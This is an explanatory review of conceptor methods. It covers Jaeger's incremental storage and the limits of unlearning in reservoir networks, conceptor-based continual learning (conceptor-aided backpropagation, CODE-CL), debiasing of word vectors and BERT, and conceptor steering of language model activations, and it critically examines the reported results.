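In the first demonstration, Jaeger loaded a 100-neuron reservoir with 16 patterns, which were sine waves or random sequences that repeat every 3 to 15 steps. With the aperture at 1,000, each conceptor was nearly hard, and each new pattern expanded the used space by about one dimension for every step in its repeating cycle. Patterns 5, 6 and 7 were exact copies of patterns 1, 2 and 3, and loading them left A essentially unchanged.

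By the sixteenth pattern, the quota of A had reached 0.99, and the network reproduced that pattern poorly. The mean recall error over all 16 patterns, relative to each pattern's own spread, was 0.078, compared with 0.063 when all 16 were loaded jointly. Joint loading spread the errors fairly evenly, while incremental loading reproduced many patterns very precisely but had one large error, on the last pattern, which no longer fitted. According to Jaeger, trying to load another pattern would fail but would not harm the stored ones.

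Each pattern in the second demonstration was a sum of two sine waves with periods √30 and √30/2, and the patterns differed only in the relative strength of the waves and the shift between them. Like the earlier sine waves, these patterns extend in all 100 directions. Jaeger used an aperture of 1.5. The first four patterns raised the quota to 0.52, and the next twelve added only 0.26. The mean recall error was 0.136, compared with 0.131 for joint loading.

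In Jaeger's interpretation, the network soon learned the family as a whole and then had little left to learn about each new member. Further simulations support this. With sixteen unrelated patterns of period 6, the increments ΔD, adjusted for the scale of the regression, stayed about the same size from first to last, whereas with the sine family they shrank towards zero. Jaeger also loaded 100 patterns of period 3 into 100 neurons, although storing them separately would require 300 dimensions. The first 20 or so behaved like unrelated patterns, and after that the network had captured the rule for the whole family.

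### When incremental storage breaks down

The guarantee for old patterns assumes that A is hard. A soft conceptor whose eigenvalues fall off gradually partly covers every direction. After a few such patterns, F only partly blocks most directions, so ΔD also acts on the activations of earlier patterns. Jaeger reports that the procedure fails when the conceptors are this soft and the patterns do not belong to one family. In the second demonstration the conceptors were just as soft, but the increments soon became too small to damage the earlier patterns.

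The remedy is to make the conceptors hard or nearly hard before using them. This can be done by setting eigenvalues above 0.5 to 1 and the others to 0, or by applying a steep S-shaped function that has almost the same effect. Jaeger tested the S-shaped version on a sequence that alternated between five-step patterns and members of the sine family. The mean recall error was 0.094 for incremental loading and 0.19 for joint loading, even though he put considerable effort into tuning joint loading. Jaeger calls this result surprising and cannot explain it.

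### Why the procedure does not run backwards

Suppose the network has stored m patterns and its owner wants to forget the last one. To recover the matrix Dᵐ⁻¹ from before that pattern was added, the owner must find the increment ΔD and subtract it from the current D. Jaeger writes that it is "intrinsically impossible to unlearn patterns selectively" in this way if one has only D, A and the conceptor C of the unwanted pattern.

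Removing a pattern is difficult because stored patterns can share weights, which also makes storage efficient. Where the last pattern shares directions with earlier ones, it reuses weights that the earlier patterns still depend on. C shows which directions the unwanted pattern uses, and A shows which directions any stored pattern uses, but neither shows which directions in C other patterns also use.

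For example, suppose one network has stored a five-step pattern once, and another has stored it twice under two names. The second loading added almost nothing to D and, with nearly hard conceptors, almost nothing to A, so the two networks have almost the same D, A and C. Deleting the pattern from the first network should remove it completely, but deleting one copy from the second should change nothing, because the other copy has to keep working. No procedure that uses only these three matrices can reliably do both.

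The owner can avoid the problem for the last pattern by saving a copy of D before each loading. To remove an earlier pattern, the owner would have to go back to the copy made before that pattern was loaded and reload all the later ones. This is because each later increment corrects whatever D failed to produce at the time, so it depends on the unwanted pattern too.

### The substitute, and a worked example

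Jaeger considers the best available option to be estimating the space of the remaining patterns as A AND NOT C (A ∧ ¬C). One then repeats the regression with this estimate as the used space and the whole input W_in p as the target, instead of only the part that D could not produce. Subtracting the resulting increment from D is meant to undo the loading.

The result is correct only if the unwanted pattern shared no directions with the others. With the changed target, the regression finds all the weights needed to generate the pattern, including those it reuses from other patterns. For one of the two identical copies above, these weights would generate the entire pattern, and subtracting them would destroy both copies. Jaeger also says that unlearning one pattern degrades or destroys others to the extent that they share directions with it.

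A small example shows how badly AND-NOT estimates the remaining space. Let C be the conceptor to remove and B the one to keep, both at aperture 1, and let A = C ∨ B. B's pattern alone uses one direction, C's pattern alone uses another, and both use a third. Each pattern has variance 4 in every direction it uses.

| Direction | C | B (the goal) | A = C ∨ B | A ∧ ¬C | A − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
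| Only B uses it | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Both use it | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.889 | 0.195 | 0.089 |
| Only C uses it | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.190 | 0 |

AND-NOT correctly leaves the first direction unchanged. It keeps 0.195 in the shared direction, where B needs 0.8, and 0.190 in the direction that only C uses, where B needs 0. The estimate therefore treats the shared direction almost exactly like one that B doesn't use, even if the shared direction carries something essential to B.

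The cause is the way AND combines variances. NOT turns C's variance of 4 into 1/4 in both directions. AND then combines this 1/4 with A's variance, which is 8 in the shared direction and 4 in the other. The result must be below 1/4, and it is 0.242 in the shared direction and 0.235 in the other. A's variance is 8 in the shared direction because two patterns used it, but this hardly affects the result.

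Changing the aperture does not help. At α = 10, AND-NOT keeps about 0.0025 in both the shared direction and the direction that only C uses, so it removes B's share along with C's. At α = 0.1, it keeps 0.038 in C's own direction, almost the same as A had there, so it removes almost nothing. At any aperture, AND-NOT assigns less than twice as much variance to the shared direction as to C's own, and the ratio approaches two only at apertures so small that NOT has no effect.

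Jaeger writes the substitute as A − C = A ∧ ¬C. The two sides are equal for hard conceptors when C lies inside A, but they differ for soft ones, as the last two columns show. Subtracting C from A clears the direction that only C uses, but it damages the shared direction even more than A ∧ ¬C does.

### Subtracting correlation matrices

There is a better way to find the space of the remaining patterns. OR adds correlation matrices, so one can undo it by subtracting them. If R_A and R_C are the correlation matrices recovered from A and C at aperture 1, the conceptor of what remains is

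B = (R_A − R_C)(R_A − R_C + I)⁻¹

In the example, R_A has variances 4, 8 and 4, and R_C has 0, 4 and 4. Subtracting R_C from R_A leaves 4, 4 and 0, which gives exactly B's factors of 0.8, 0.8 and 0. Jaeger's theory of abstraction contains an explicit formula for such a B that also covers eigenvalues of 0 and 1, but Jaeger does not propose it as a replacement for AND-NOT in unlearning.

Subtraction recovers B exactly only if the owner kept the conceptor C that went into A. An estimate of C from new recordings will differ slightly. If the new estimate gives a variance of 4.4 in the direction that only C uses, subtraction leaves −0.4 there, which is impossible because a variance can't be negative.

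The conceptors must also be soft. If they are hard, all three entries of A are 1, and those of C are 0, 1 and 1. The shared direction then has the same entries as the one that only C uses, so the formula can only return one of several conceptors that would fit. The conceptors in the first demonstration were nearly hard. At an aperture of 1,000, a direction of variance 0.1 has the factor 0.99999 if one pattern uses it and 0.999995 if two do. One of Jaeger's remedies for storing arbitrary patterns, setting eigenvalues to exactly 0 or 1, erases even this small difference, which is needed to remove a pattern later.

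### The weights are a separate problem

Knowing B tells the owner which directions to protect, but D still contains the increment for the unwanted pattern. For the pattern loaded last, a little algebra goes further than Jaeger's remark suggests, provided that the owner has the recording as well as the conceptor. Let R be the correlation matrix of that pattern's activations, G the average of W_in p(n+1) x(n)', A the used space before the loading, and F = I − A. The increment solved a regression in which the old matrix was the current D minus ΔD. Substituting this into the condition for the minimum gives

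ΔD (ρI − A R F) = (G − D R) F

Everything except ΔD is known, so one can usually solve for ΔD, although small errors in the matrices may have large effects when ρ is small. The claim that removal is "intrinsically impossible" therefore holds for someone who has only D, A and C, since G depends on the recording. The equation also removes patterns only in the reverse of the order in which they were loaded. Removing the third of ten patterns means removing the last eight and then reloading seven of them, which requires recordings of all eight.

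If the original recordings are missing, the network may be able to regenerate them. Jaeger assumes that the patterns to be preserved are unknown, but an owner who still has those patterns' conceptors can replay them and load the replays into a fresh reservoir. Any recall errors would carry over, including the large error for the last pattern loaded into a full network.

Sometimes there is no separate item to remove. In the sine family, the increments for later patterns were close to zero, so subtracting one changes very little. The network could still produce the pattern because it has learned the rule that generates it. In another experiment, Jaeger loaded up to 100 patterns from a similar family into one reservoir, then played it short cues from both stored and new patterns. With few patterns loaded, the network recalled the stored ones better, but beyond a certain number it recalled both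 kinds equally well. Restoring the weights such a network would have had without one pattern does not stop it from producing that pattern, since it can produce members of the family that it never stored.

### How deep networks took up NOT

The negated used space is good at protecting old learning, and later work used it for that. Neural networks tend to lose earlier skills when they train on something new, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *Overcoming Catastrophic Interference by Conceptors* (He and Jaeger, 2017) extends incremental storage to networks with several layers. Its method, conceptor-aided backpropagation, is named after backpropagation, the standard way of computing how each weight should change to reduce the error.

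Take a layer with weights W and input x, and let g be the rate at which the error changes with the layer's output. The ordinary gradient for W is gx'. He and Jaeger multiply it by the free space of earlier tasks, F = ¬A:

change in W = −η g x'F

where η sets the step size. The effect on an input u from an earlier task is −η g x'Fu. If u lies in the used space, Fu is close to zero, and the layer responds to u almost as before. The full method also includes a penalty on how far the weights move from their values after the previous task. When the network has learned a task, He and Jaeger compute a conceptor for each layer that feeds into weights and add it to that layer's record with OR. For the 784 pixels of 55,000 training images, computing the conceptor took 0.42 seconds on a notebook computer.

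They tested the method on the MNIST digits in two ways, and He and Jaeger (2018) report the same results in *Overcoming Catastrophic Interference Using Conceptor-Aided Backpropagation*. In the permuted test, the network learns ten tasks in sequence, each shuffling the pixels of every image in a different fixed order. A network with 100 hidden neurons averaged 95.2 percent over the ten tasks at the end. Elastic weight consolidation, a leading alternative at the time, slows changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Other researchers had measured about 93 percent for it with a larger network. The second task raised the input layer's quota by 0.1 and the tenth by only 0.03, because later tasks increasingly fell into space already in use.

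In the disjoint test, the network learns the digits 0 to 4, then the digits 5 to 9, and must finally classify all ten. Conceptor-aided backpropagation reached 94.91 percent accuracy, compared with 94.12 for the best earlier method and 52.72 for elastic weight consolidation. The earlier figures come from another group's larger network, so the 0.8-point lead over the best earlier method is weak evidence that conceptor-aided backpropagation is better. The 42-point gap to elastic weight consolidation is too large to dismiss for that reason.

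In the disjoint test, He and Jaeger measured an overlap of about 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the input conceptors for the two halves of the digits. The overlap for original and shuffled images was about 0.3. When they filtered images of one half through the negation of the other half's conceptor, the digits became much less legible. The input layer had to learn the second half mostly from these faint remainders, yet the network still classified nearly 95 percent of the images correctly. An image that looks mostly erased to a person can evidently still contain enough for a network to recognise the digit. He and Jaeger nevertheless regard overlap as the method's main limitation, because it leaves little free space to correct errors, and they suggest finding a way to adjust weights inside shared directions.

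### CODE-CL and the shared directions

Several methods outside the conceptor literature use a hard version of the same rule. Gradient Projection Memory, summarised in *Task-Agnostic Federated Continual Learning via Replay-Free Gradient Projection* (2025), finds the dominant directions of each layer's input after every task and adds them to a stored set. It then removes from later weight changes any part that lies in the space spanned by that set. In conceptor terms, the method applies a hard NOT to a hard OR. *Mathematics of Continual Learning* (2025) derives such rules from linear models, where the projection removes the part of the gradient that lies along earlier inputs, and then applies them layer by layer to deep networks.

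A hard projection freezes every direction it protects, including those that a new task could use. *CODE-CL* (Apolinario, Choudhary and Roy, 2024) loosens this restriction with soft conceptors. It uses the gradient rule from conceptor-aided backpropagation, replacing a layer's gradient ∇L with ∇L(I − C), where C is now the accumulated conceptor of all earlier tasks. *CODE-CL* adds a special treatment of shared directions.

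Before training on a new task, they run some of its data through the network, compute a provisional conceptor for each layer, and combine it with C by AND. If the quota of the result is large enough relative to that of C, the tasks share a substantial part of the space. They then take the K strongest shared directions as the columns of a matrix U and use the weights

W_eff = W(I + U M U')

for the new task. M is a small K × K matrix that belongs to this task alone and that training can change freely. It remixes the shared components of the input before they reach W, while the gradient rule continues to protect W itself. After training, OR adds the new task to C.

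Apolinario and colleagues tested this on image classification with K = 80. One benchmark splits the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 into ten tasks, another splits a hundred ImageNet classes into twenty tasks, and the third uses five datasets in sequence. The network has a separate output layer for each task and is given the task label for each image, which makes the problem easier than the one with disjoint digits. The table gives the average accuracy in percent at the end of training. Joint training means learning all tasks at once.

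| Benchmark | CODE-CL | Gradient Projection Memory | Best other sequential method | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-100 | 77.21 | 72.06 | 75.69 | 79.58 |
| Split miniImageNet | 71.16 | 66.26 | 69.92 | 69.46 |
| Five datasets | 93.51 | 90.70 | 92.81 | 91.54 |

CODE-CL beats joint training on two of the three benchmarks. Apolinario and colleagues attribute this to useful transfer between tasks, but they took the joint-training figures from an earlier paper, so differences in training may also contribute.

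CODE-CL's gain on Split CIFAR-100 comes from learning new tasks considerably better, although it forgets slightly more than Gradient Projection Memory. Accuracy on earlier tasks later fell by an average of 1.1 points, compared with 0.2 for Gradient Projection Memory. A larger aperture α protects more directions more fully, which reduces forgetting but leaves less room to learn. Accuracy peaked at α = 6 on Split CIFAR-100 and at α = 16 on Split miniImageNet. Treating shared directions separately also helped when tasks had classes in common. On seven overlapping tasks drawn from 50 CIFAR-100 classes, CODE-CL reached 76.89 percent accuracy, compared with 75.01 for the best competitor and 71.62 for Gradient Projection Memory.

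Deleting a task from such a network poses the same problem as deleting a pattern from a reservoir. Discarding the task's matrix M and its output layer disables the task, much as discarding a conceptor stops a reservoir from replaying a pattern, but the changes that training made to W remain. Changing W without harming the other tasks would require a conceptor for those tasks alone, and CODE-CL stores only the combined one. AND-NOT would estimate it as poorly as in the three-direction example. Subtracting correlation matrices would work if someone had also kept the deleted task's own conceptor. Many unlearning methods don't need this conceptor because they use a retain set, which contains examples of what the network must preserve.

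OR can also combine the components that a filter should remove. In *Continual Learning for Sentence Representations Using Conceptors*, Liu, Ungar and Sedoc (2019) represent a sentence by a weighted average of its word vectors. These averages share strong components that reflect common words and the general style of a corpus more than the meaning of the sentence. To filter them out, they start with a conceptor C of very common words such as "the", use OR to add each new corpus to C, and multiply every sentence vector by I − C. Over a sequence of five corpora, from news to tweets, the similarity of the filtered vectors agreed better with human judgements than that of a standard method, which removes a single direction and recomputes it from all the data whenever a corpus arrives. The average correlation was 69.7 percent instead of 66.5 for news, and 62.5 instead of 55.5 for forum posts. Most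 of the gain on forum posts came from the common words, since the initial conceptor already reached 61.5 without any training corpus.

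## What has NOT removed from word vectors and text encoders?

Liu, Ungar and Sedoc first used their sentence filter on single words. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe assign each word one fixed vector, based on the words that tend to appear near it. Mu and Viswanath had found that the few directions in which these vectors vary the most mainly reflect how often a word occurs, which has little to do with its meaning. They therefore subtracted the mean vector and deleted the top two or three directions. *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (Liu, Ungar and Sedoc, 2018) replaced this deletion with NOT.

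They compute the correlation matrix from the vectors of words that occur at least 200 times in Wikipedia, without subtracting the mean. They then form the conceptor C at aperture 2 and multiply every word vector by I − C. This reduces a vector's component along a direction of variance 1 to 20 percent of its length, and its component along a direction of variance 0.01 to 96 percent.

They tested the result by comparing the cosine similarity of word pairs with human ratings. The table gives the correlations, multiplied by 100, for three of their seven benchmarks.

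| Benchmark and vectors | Original | Top directions deleted | Conceptor negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex, word2vec | 44.20 | 45.10 | 46.82 |
| SimLex, GloVe | 40.83 | 44.97 | 48.53 |
| SimVerb, word2vec | 36.35 | 36.50 | 38.30 |
| SimVerb, GloVe | 28.33 | 32.23 | 36.36 |
| MTurk, word2vec | 68.23 | 69.35 | 66.81 |

NOT gave the best score in 12 of the 14 combinations of benchmark and vectors. It was also best in 8 of 10 combinations on sentence similarity, but the word2vec score fell from 53 to 35 on one set of machine-translated parliamentary sentences. Neither method visibly helped Fasttext, which builds its vectors partly from pieces of words. Liu and colleagues suspect that using these pieces already suppresses information about word frequency.

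They also tried text classification, where NOT and deletion gave equivalent results. They point out that a neural network can in principle absorb either kind of filter during training. NOT had shrunk the frequency directions, which is enough to improve cosine similarities, but a trained classifier can scale those directions back up.

A companion paper by Liu, Sedoc and Ungar (2018), *Correcting the Common Discourse Bias in Linear Representation of Sentences using Conceptors*, shows why a soft filter suits this job. They found that the vectors of very common words span the entire space, as the sine waves did in Jaeger's reservoir, so there is no natural point at which a hard projection should stop removing directions. On pairs of clinical sentences, applying NOT at aperture 1 gave results that agreed better with human ratings than deleting the single strongest direction did.

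### Debiasing with word lists

Word vectors also pick up stereotypes. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that word2vec completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". They proposed hard debiasing, which deletes a gender direction from the vectors of words that should be neutral. Karve, Ungar and Sedoc used NOT instead in *Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT* (2019). They fitted a conceptor to the vectors of gendered words, negated it, and multiplied all vectors by the result.

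They used three lists of gendered words: pronouns and family terms, a longer list with words such as "prince" and "hostess", and first names. They either pooled the lists or computed a conceptor for each and combined the conceptors with OR. For race, they used a list of European American and African American names.

Their measure was the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan and colleagues modelled on a psychological test of implicit attitudes. It takes two sets of target words, such as career words X and family words Y, and two sets of attribute words, such as male names A and female names B. For each target word w, one computes how much closer it lies to A than to B:

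s(w) = (mean cosine of w with A) − (mean cosine of w with B)

The effect size is

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

A d of 0 means career and family words lean towards male names equally on average. When the target sets are the same size, d cannot exceed 2.

Karve and colleagues tested three kinds of fixed word vectors and two text encoders, ELMo and BERT, which give a word a different vector in each sentence. The table shows d before and after debiasing. The gender columns use the OR of the three lists.

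| Vectors | Career/family, gender | Maths/arts, gender | Science/arts, gender | Pleasant/unpleasant, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 1.78 → −0.51 | 1.09 → −0.48 | 1.34 → 0.60 | 1.35 → 0.69 |
| word2vec | 1.81 → 0.84 | 1.00 → −0.47 | 1.16 → 0.09 | −0.27 → −0.55 |
| Fasttext | 1.67 → 0.24 | 1.19 → −0.46 | 1.48 → 0.89 | 0.41 → −0.27 |
| ELMo | 1.79 → −0.85 | 0.94 → 0.53 | 1.32 → 0.82 | 1.37 → −0.45 |
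| BERT | 1.21 → 0.97 | 0.23 → −0.07 | −0.91 → 0.97 | 0.92 → 0.36 |

In 18 of the 20 cases, d moved closer to zero. In nine cases it also changed sign, so some of the filters overcorrected. The significance test that Karve and colleagues used does not detect this overcorrection because it is one-sided and covers only bias in the stereotypical direction. For ELMo's career and family words, the p-value after debiasing is a reassuring 0.96, but a test in the opposite direction would give about 0.04, which suggests a reversed association.

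In Karve and colleagues' tests, NOT brought d closer to zero than the hard debiasing method of Bolukbasi and colleagues in 21 of 36 comparisons using the same word lists. It did so in all 12 for career and family, 6 of 12 for maths and arts, and 3 of 12 for science and arts. These results are more mixed than Karve and colleagues' claim that conceptors nearly always outperform hard debiasing. Conceptors can also use OR, which hard debiasing lacks and which often improved the scores.

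BERT was the clear exception. For science and arts, the OR filter changed the score from −0.91 to 0.97. The pronoun list alone slightly worsened the career and family score, from 1.21 to 1.31. Karve and colleagues suggested that the aperture might need tuning, or that the lists might not capture gender in BERT.

### What a gendered word list contains

Like the conceptor for positive sentences, one fitted to gendered words mostly captures things other than the intended contrast. Suppose that the vectors for "he" and "she" have length 1 and a cosine of 0.8. Without centring, their correlation matrix has variance 0.9 along their shared direction and 0.1 along the difference between them. At aperture 2, NOT keeps 22 percent of the shared direction and 71 percent of the difference, so it damps what the words have in common far more than the contrast it was meant to remove.

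Karve and colleagues did not centre their vectors, and their similarity scores suggest something like this happened. Negating the conceptor of all gender words raised GloVe's SimLex score from 40.8 to 45.9 and its SimVerb score from 28.4 to 34.5. These gains are about two thirds to three quarters of those from negating the conceptor of the whole vocabulary, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different correlation coefficients. There is little reason to expect such a broad improvement from removing only gender.

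Sedoc and Ungar (2019), in *The Role of Protected Class Word Lists in Bias Identification*, recommend subtracting the mean, but this does not solve the whole problem. They plotted the vectors that BERT and ELMo give to gendered words in many sentences. With only "man" and "woman", the strongest direction cleanly separated the two words, but after they added "boy" and "girl", it separated adults from children. The pair "male" and "female" also worked badly, because writers seldom use these words for people except to mark something unusual, as in "male model".

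Their remedy is to fit a separate conceptor to each group of similar words and join the conceptors with OR. This also stops long lists from outweighing short ones. One later set of lists had 22 pronouns and family terms, 388 other gendered words and 7,578 first names. If each word counts once, names make up 95 percent of the pooled list, whereas OR gives all three groups equal weight.

However, OR also widens the aperture compared with pooling, by a factor of √3 if the three groups have the same correlation matrix. Part of OR's advantage may therefore come from stronger damping.

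### An independent comparison on religion

The same group had developed and tested conceptor debiasing, so an outside comparison is useful. *'Thy algorithm shalt not bear false witness'* (Schlender and Spanakis, 2020) compared conceptor debiasing, with an aperture of 10, to hard debiasing and SoftWEAT on bias among Christianity, Islam and Judaism. Hard debiasing deletes a subspace for religion, while SoftWEAT shifts only the religious terms and their neighbours.

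| Method | WEAT: word2vec | WEAT: GloVe | WEAT: ConceptNet | Mean cosine: word2vec | Mean cosine: GloVe | Mean cosine: ConceptNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.676 | 0.767 | 0.118 | 0.168 | 0.005 |
| Conceptor | 0.171 | 0.063 | 0.303 | 0.004 | 0.0003 | 0.003 |
| Hard debiasing | 0.001 | 0.038 | 0.004 | 0.110 | 0.156 | 0.006 |
| SoftWEAT | 0.316 | 0.410 | 0.836 | 0.078 | 0.119 | 0.014 |

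Hard debiasing scored best on WEAT for all three sets of vectors. It also scored best on a third measure, in which a sentiment classifier is trained on ordinary words and then tested for whether it rates one religion's terms as more negative than another's. With the original word2vec vectors, the classifier rated Islamic terms the most negative of the three religions. After conceptor debiasing, it rated them the least negative, so NOT changed the order of the religions but did not make their ratings equal.

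Conceptors scored best on mean cosine, the average closeness of religious terms to the attribute words. Schlender and Spanakis recommend conceptors because they did reasonably well on every measure. But mean cosine is a doubtful measure of bias, because if all words share a strong direction, damping it pushes their cosines towards zero whether or not the words have anything to do with religion.

Popović, Lemmerich and Strohmaier, who devised SoftWEAT, concluded in *Joint Multiclass Debiasing of Word Embeddings* (2020) that neither SoftWEAT nor conceptor debiasing outperforms the other. They also observed that conceptor debiasing narrows the range of angles between words, which fits the idea that it changes the whole space, not only the biased words.

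### Returning to BERT

In *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models*, Yifei, Ungar and Sedoc (2022) revisited the failure on BERT and attributed it to a poor choice of gendered words. Their improved method takes each word's vectors from sentences in the Brown Corpus, a collection of mostly formal American prose, discards outlying words, and combines three word lists with OR.

They measured bias with SEAT, a version of WEAT that places the words in template sentences, and averaged the absolute effect size over six gender tests. Filtering BERT's output through NOT lowered the average from 0.620 to 0.311. The lower figure comes from the best of dozens of combinations of corpus, word list and outlier threshold. They compared these combinations on SEAT itself, so the figure probably overstates the method's effect somewhat. When they kept the outliers, the average was 0.358.

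The word lists may not be the main cause. Yifei and colleagues drew their three lists from the same sources as Karve and colleagues, and on the Brown Corpus each unfiltered list on its own lowered the score to between 0.386 and 0.464. They also fixed errors in the earlier code, changed how they handled words that BERT splits into pieces, and used a smaller BERT model and a different test, so it is unclear which change made the difference.

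They kept the aperture at 1 because searching for a better one did not help, which counts against the idea that OR works mainly by widening the aperture. However, the aperture they actually used is uncertain, because their printed algorithm omits their formula's division by the number of vectors n. Omitting it would make the aperture √n times wider.

NOT also lowered the average for the other models tested, though less for the largest ones. Without tuning, the average fell from 0.812 to 0.639 for GPT2-large and from 0.940 to 0.833 for GPT-J. For BERT, INLP (iterative nullspace projection) did better than NOT, with an average of 0.204. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict gender, deletes the directions the classifier uses, and repeats.

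Yifei and colleagues built NOT into BERT by placing a negated conceptor after every layer and continuing training for one pass through Wikipedia.

| Filters in the layers | Weights | Average SEAT score |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0.620 |
| Yes | Original | 0.336 |
| Yes | Trained further | 0.280 |
| No | Trained further | 0.592 |

Without the filters, the retrained model scored almost the same as the original, so training with them had barely changed the associations in the weights. The score also fluctuated and rose again during training, and Yifei and colleagues suggest the model may have been relearning the bias.

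Filtering the output did not noticeably harm language understanding. The average score on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, rose from 77.74 to 79.51. Most of the rise comes from one small task, WNLI, on which the original model scored below chance. Without that task, the average gain is about 0.6 points. With filters in every layer, the average fell to 76.71.

WinoBias is a more demanding test because it measures what the model does with a text. The model must work out which occupation a pronoun refers to in sentences that match a stereotype ("her" for the nurse) or contradict it. One score is the accuracy gap between male and female pronouns, and another is the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

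| Model | Gap between male and female pronouns | Gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 38.3 | 11.2 |
| Output filtered with NOT | 22.3 | 27.0 |
| Filters in every layer, trained further | 17.0 | 4.1 |

Filtering the output halved the SEAT score but more than doubled the model's reliance on stereotypes. Yifei and colleagues call this an acceptable trade-off because the two gaps tend to move in opposite directions. The result shows that a lower association score does not always mean less stereotyped behaviour. The version with filters in every layer reduced both gaps, partly because its score on stereotypical sentences with male pronouns fell from 66 to 41.

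### Gender and race together

Yifei and colleagues also tested biases that involve gender and race at once, such as associations with African American women. They combined a gender conceptor and a race conceptor with AND, then negated the result. The average score on five such tests fell from 0.673 to 0.434. They report averages of 0.613 for the gender conceptor alone and 0.635 for the race conceptor alone. However, their table lists identical values for these two on all five tests, and those values average 0.635, so the table's gender values are probably a copying error.

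The result is odd, because AND keeps only what both conceptors keep. Negating G ∧ R therefore removes no more in any direction than negating G or R alone. To remove both attributes, one would negate G ∨ R. On the separate tests, the AND filter barely lowered the gender score (from 0.620 to 0.591) or the race score (from 0.620 to 0.604). A weaker filter can still produce a lower score, since cosines depend on the balance between directions and need not fall steadily as the filter gets stronger. This makes it hard to attribute the drop to the logic of AND.

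### Can one still tell which words were gendered?

WEAT and SEAT compare average associations, so opposite associations can cancel out. Suppose one career word leans towards male names by 0.3 and another leans towards female names by 0.3, and the same is true of two family words. The effect size d is then zero, even though every word has a gender association.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether gender information remains after debiasing in two sets of word vectors: word2vec after hard debiasing, and GN-GloVe, a version of GloVe trained to concentrate gender in one coordinate that users can then drop. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, excluding words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition, and clustered their debiased vectors into two groups. The groups matched the words' original bias for 92.5 percent of the words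 after hard debiasing and 85.6 percent in GN-GloVe. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It predicted the original bias with 88.9 percent accuracy after hard debiasing and 96.5 percent in GN-GloVe, compared with over 98 percent before debiasing.

After debiasing, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Deleting one direction hardly changes most distances between words, so words with similar stereotypes stay close together. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that such methods mostly hide the bias.

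They did not test conceptors, and none of the conceptor studies described here ran their clustering or classification tests. Among the conceptor researchers, Karve and colleagues acknowledge that WEAT can miss remaining bias, and Sedoc and Ungar warn that later tasks may undo the mitigation. Yifei and colleagues added WinoBias because SEAT can detect bias but cannot show that it is absent.

NOT might do better on the clustering test than deleting one direction, because it damps many directions at once. *Double-Hard Debias* (2020) gives some evidence for this, as it projects out one of the dominant directions of the vectors before applying hard debiasing. On word2vec, clustering accuracy fell to 71.0 percent for the 100 most biased words of each gender, 52.3 percent for the top 500 and 56.7 percent for the top 1,000, where 50 percent is chance. NOT would probably have more trouble passing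 the classifier test, since a new classifier can learn to undo a soft filter.

More recent work chooses directions by how well they predict a sensitive attribute. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) uses INLP to find several such directions in models that process images and text, then projects them out. A conceptor could miss such a direction if the embeddings vary little along it, just as one of Jaeger's conceptors missed the punches in the boxing jab. NOT would then leave that direction almost untouched.

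## What do the operations do to the text a language model writes?

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token passes through a stack of layers. Steering means changing the activation at one layer as the model writes. Steering with a conceptor is a harder test of the operations than word vectors are, because the rest of the model must still be able to use the filtered activations.

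### Filtering and adding

Most steering methods add a fixed vector v to the activation. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, names addition as the most popular approach and lists filtering with a conceptor separately as "soft projection". Researchers have used conceptors in several ways, which the toy layer can illustrate. In these examples, C has the factors 0.8 and 0.2, and the two activations differ only in the sign of their first number. The arrow means "becomes".

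| Method | Rule | (1, 1) becomes | (−1, 1) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, v = (1, 0) | x → x + v | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Replacement, β = 2 | x → βCx | (1.6, 0.4) | (−1.6, 0.4) |
| Interpolation, s = 0.6 | x → (1 − s)x + sCx | (0.88, 0.52) | (−0.88, 0.52) |
| Centred form, β = 2, m = (0.5, 0) | x → m + βC(x − m) | (1.3, 0.4) | (−1.9, 0.4) |

The gain β rescales the filtered activation, s is its share of the mixture, and m is the average activation of the sentences used to compute C.

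Addition moves every activation by the same amount in the same direction. A conceptor multiplies the existing activation, so replacement moves each of the two inputs further from zero on the side where it started. If the first axis stood for sentiment, addition would make all text more positive, while replacement would make positive text more positive and negative text more negative.

Interpolation never enlarges any component of the activation, because it multiplies the component along each direction by 1 − s(1 − c), which lies between 1 − s and 1. It can still strengthen a concept by shrinking the other components, because models such as Gemma, Qwen and Llama rescale the activation to a standard length before each layer processes it. The proportions among directions therefore matter more than the overall size.

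The centred form expands to βCx + (I − βC)m. The matrix product βCx filters x, and the fixed vector (I − βC)m is added to the result, so a change in the text could come from either part.

### Single-token answers

Postmus and Abreu introduced conceptors to this kind of steering in 2024. They tested the open models GPT-J and GPT-NeoX on simple word tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or translating it into French. For each task, they showed the model lists of examples and computed a conceptor from the resulting activations. They then gave the model a new word without examples, applied the replacement rule at one layer, and checked the next token. Conceptors generally did better than adding a vector.

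They also tried three tasks that each combine two simple ones. Joining the two conceptors with AND worked better than combining the two steering vectors additively. The reason is unclear, since AND keeps the directions that the two tasks share, while a model doing both at once would seem to need the directions of each. The shared directions may carry something more general, such as the instruction to transform the word and stop.

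Razdan and Balamurugan ran a similar comparison on two Qwen models and a Llama model. Conceptors did as well as or better than adding a vector in 14 of 18 cases. But the researchers tried 24 combinations of aperture and gain at every layer for the conceptor and a single strength for the added vector, so the conceptor had many more chances to score well. They also counted an answer as correct if the next token began with the first three letters of the expected word.

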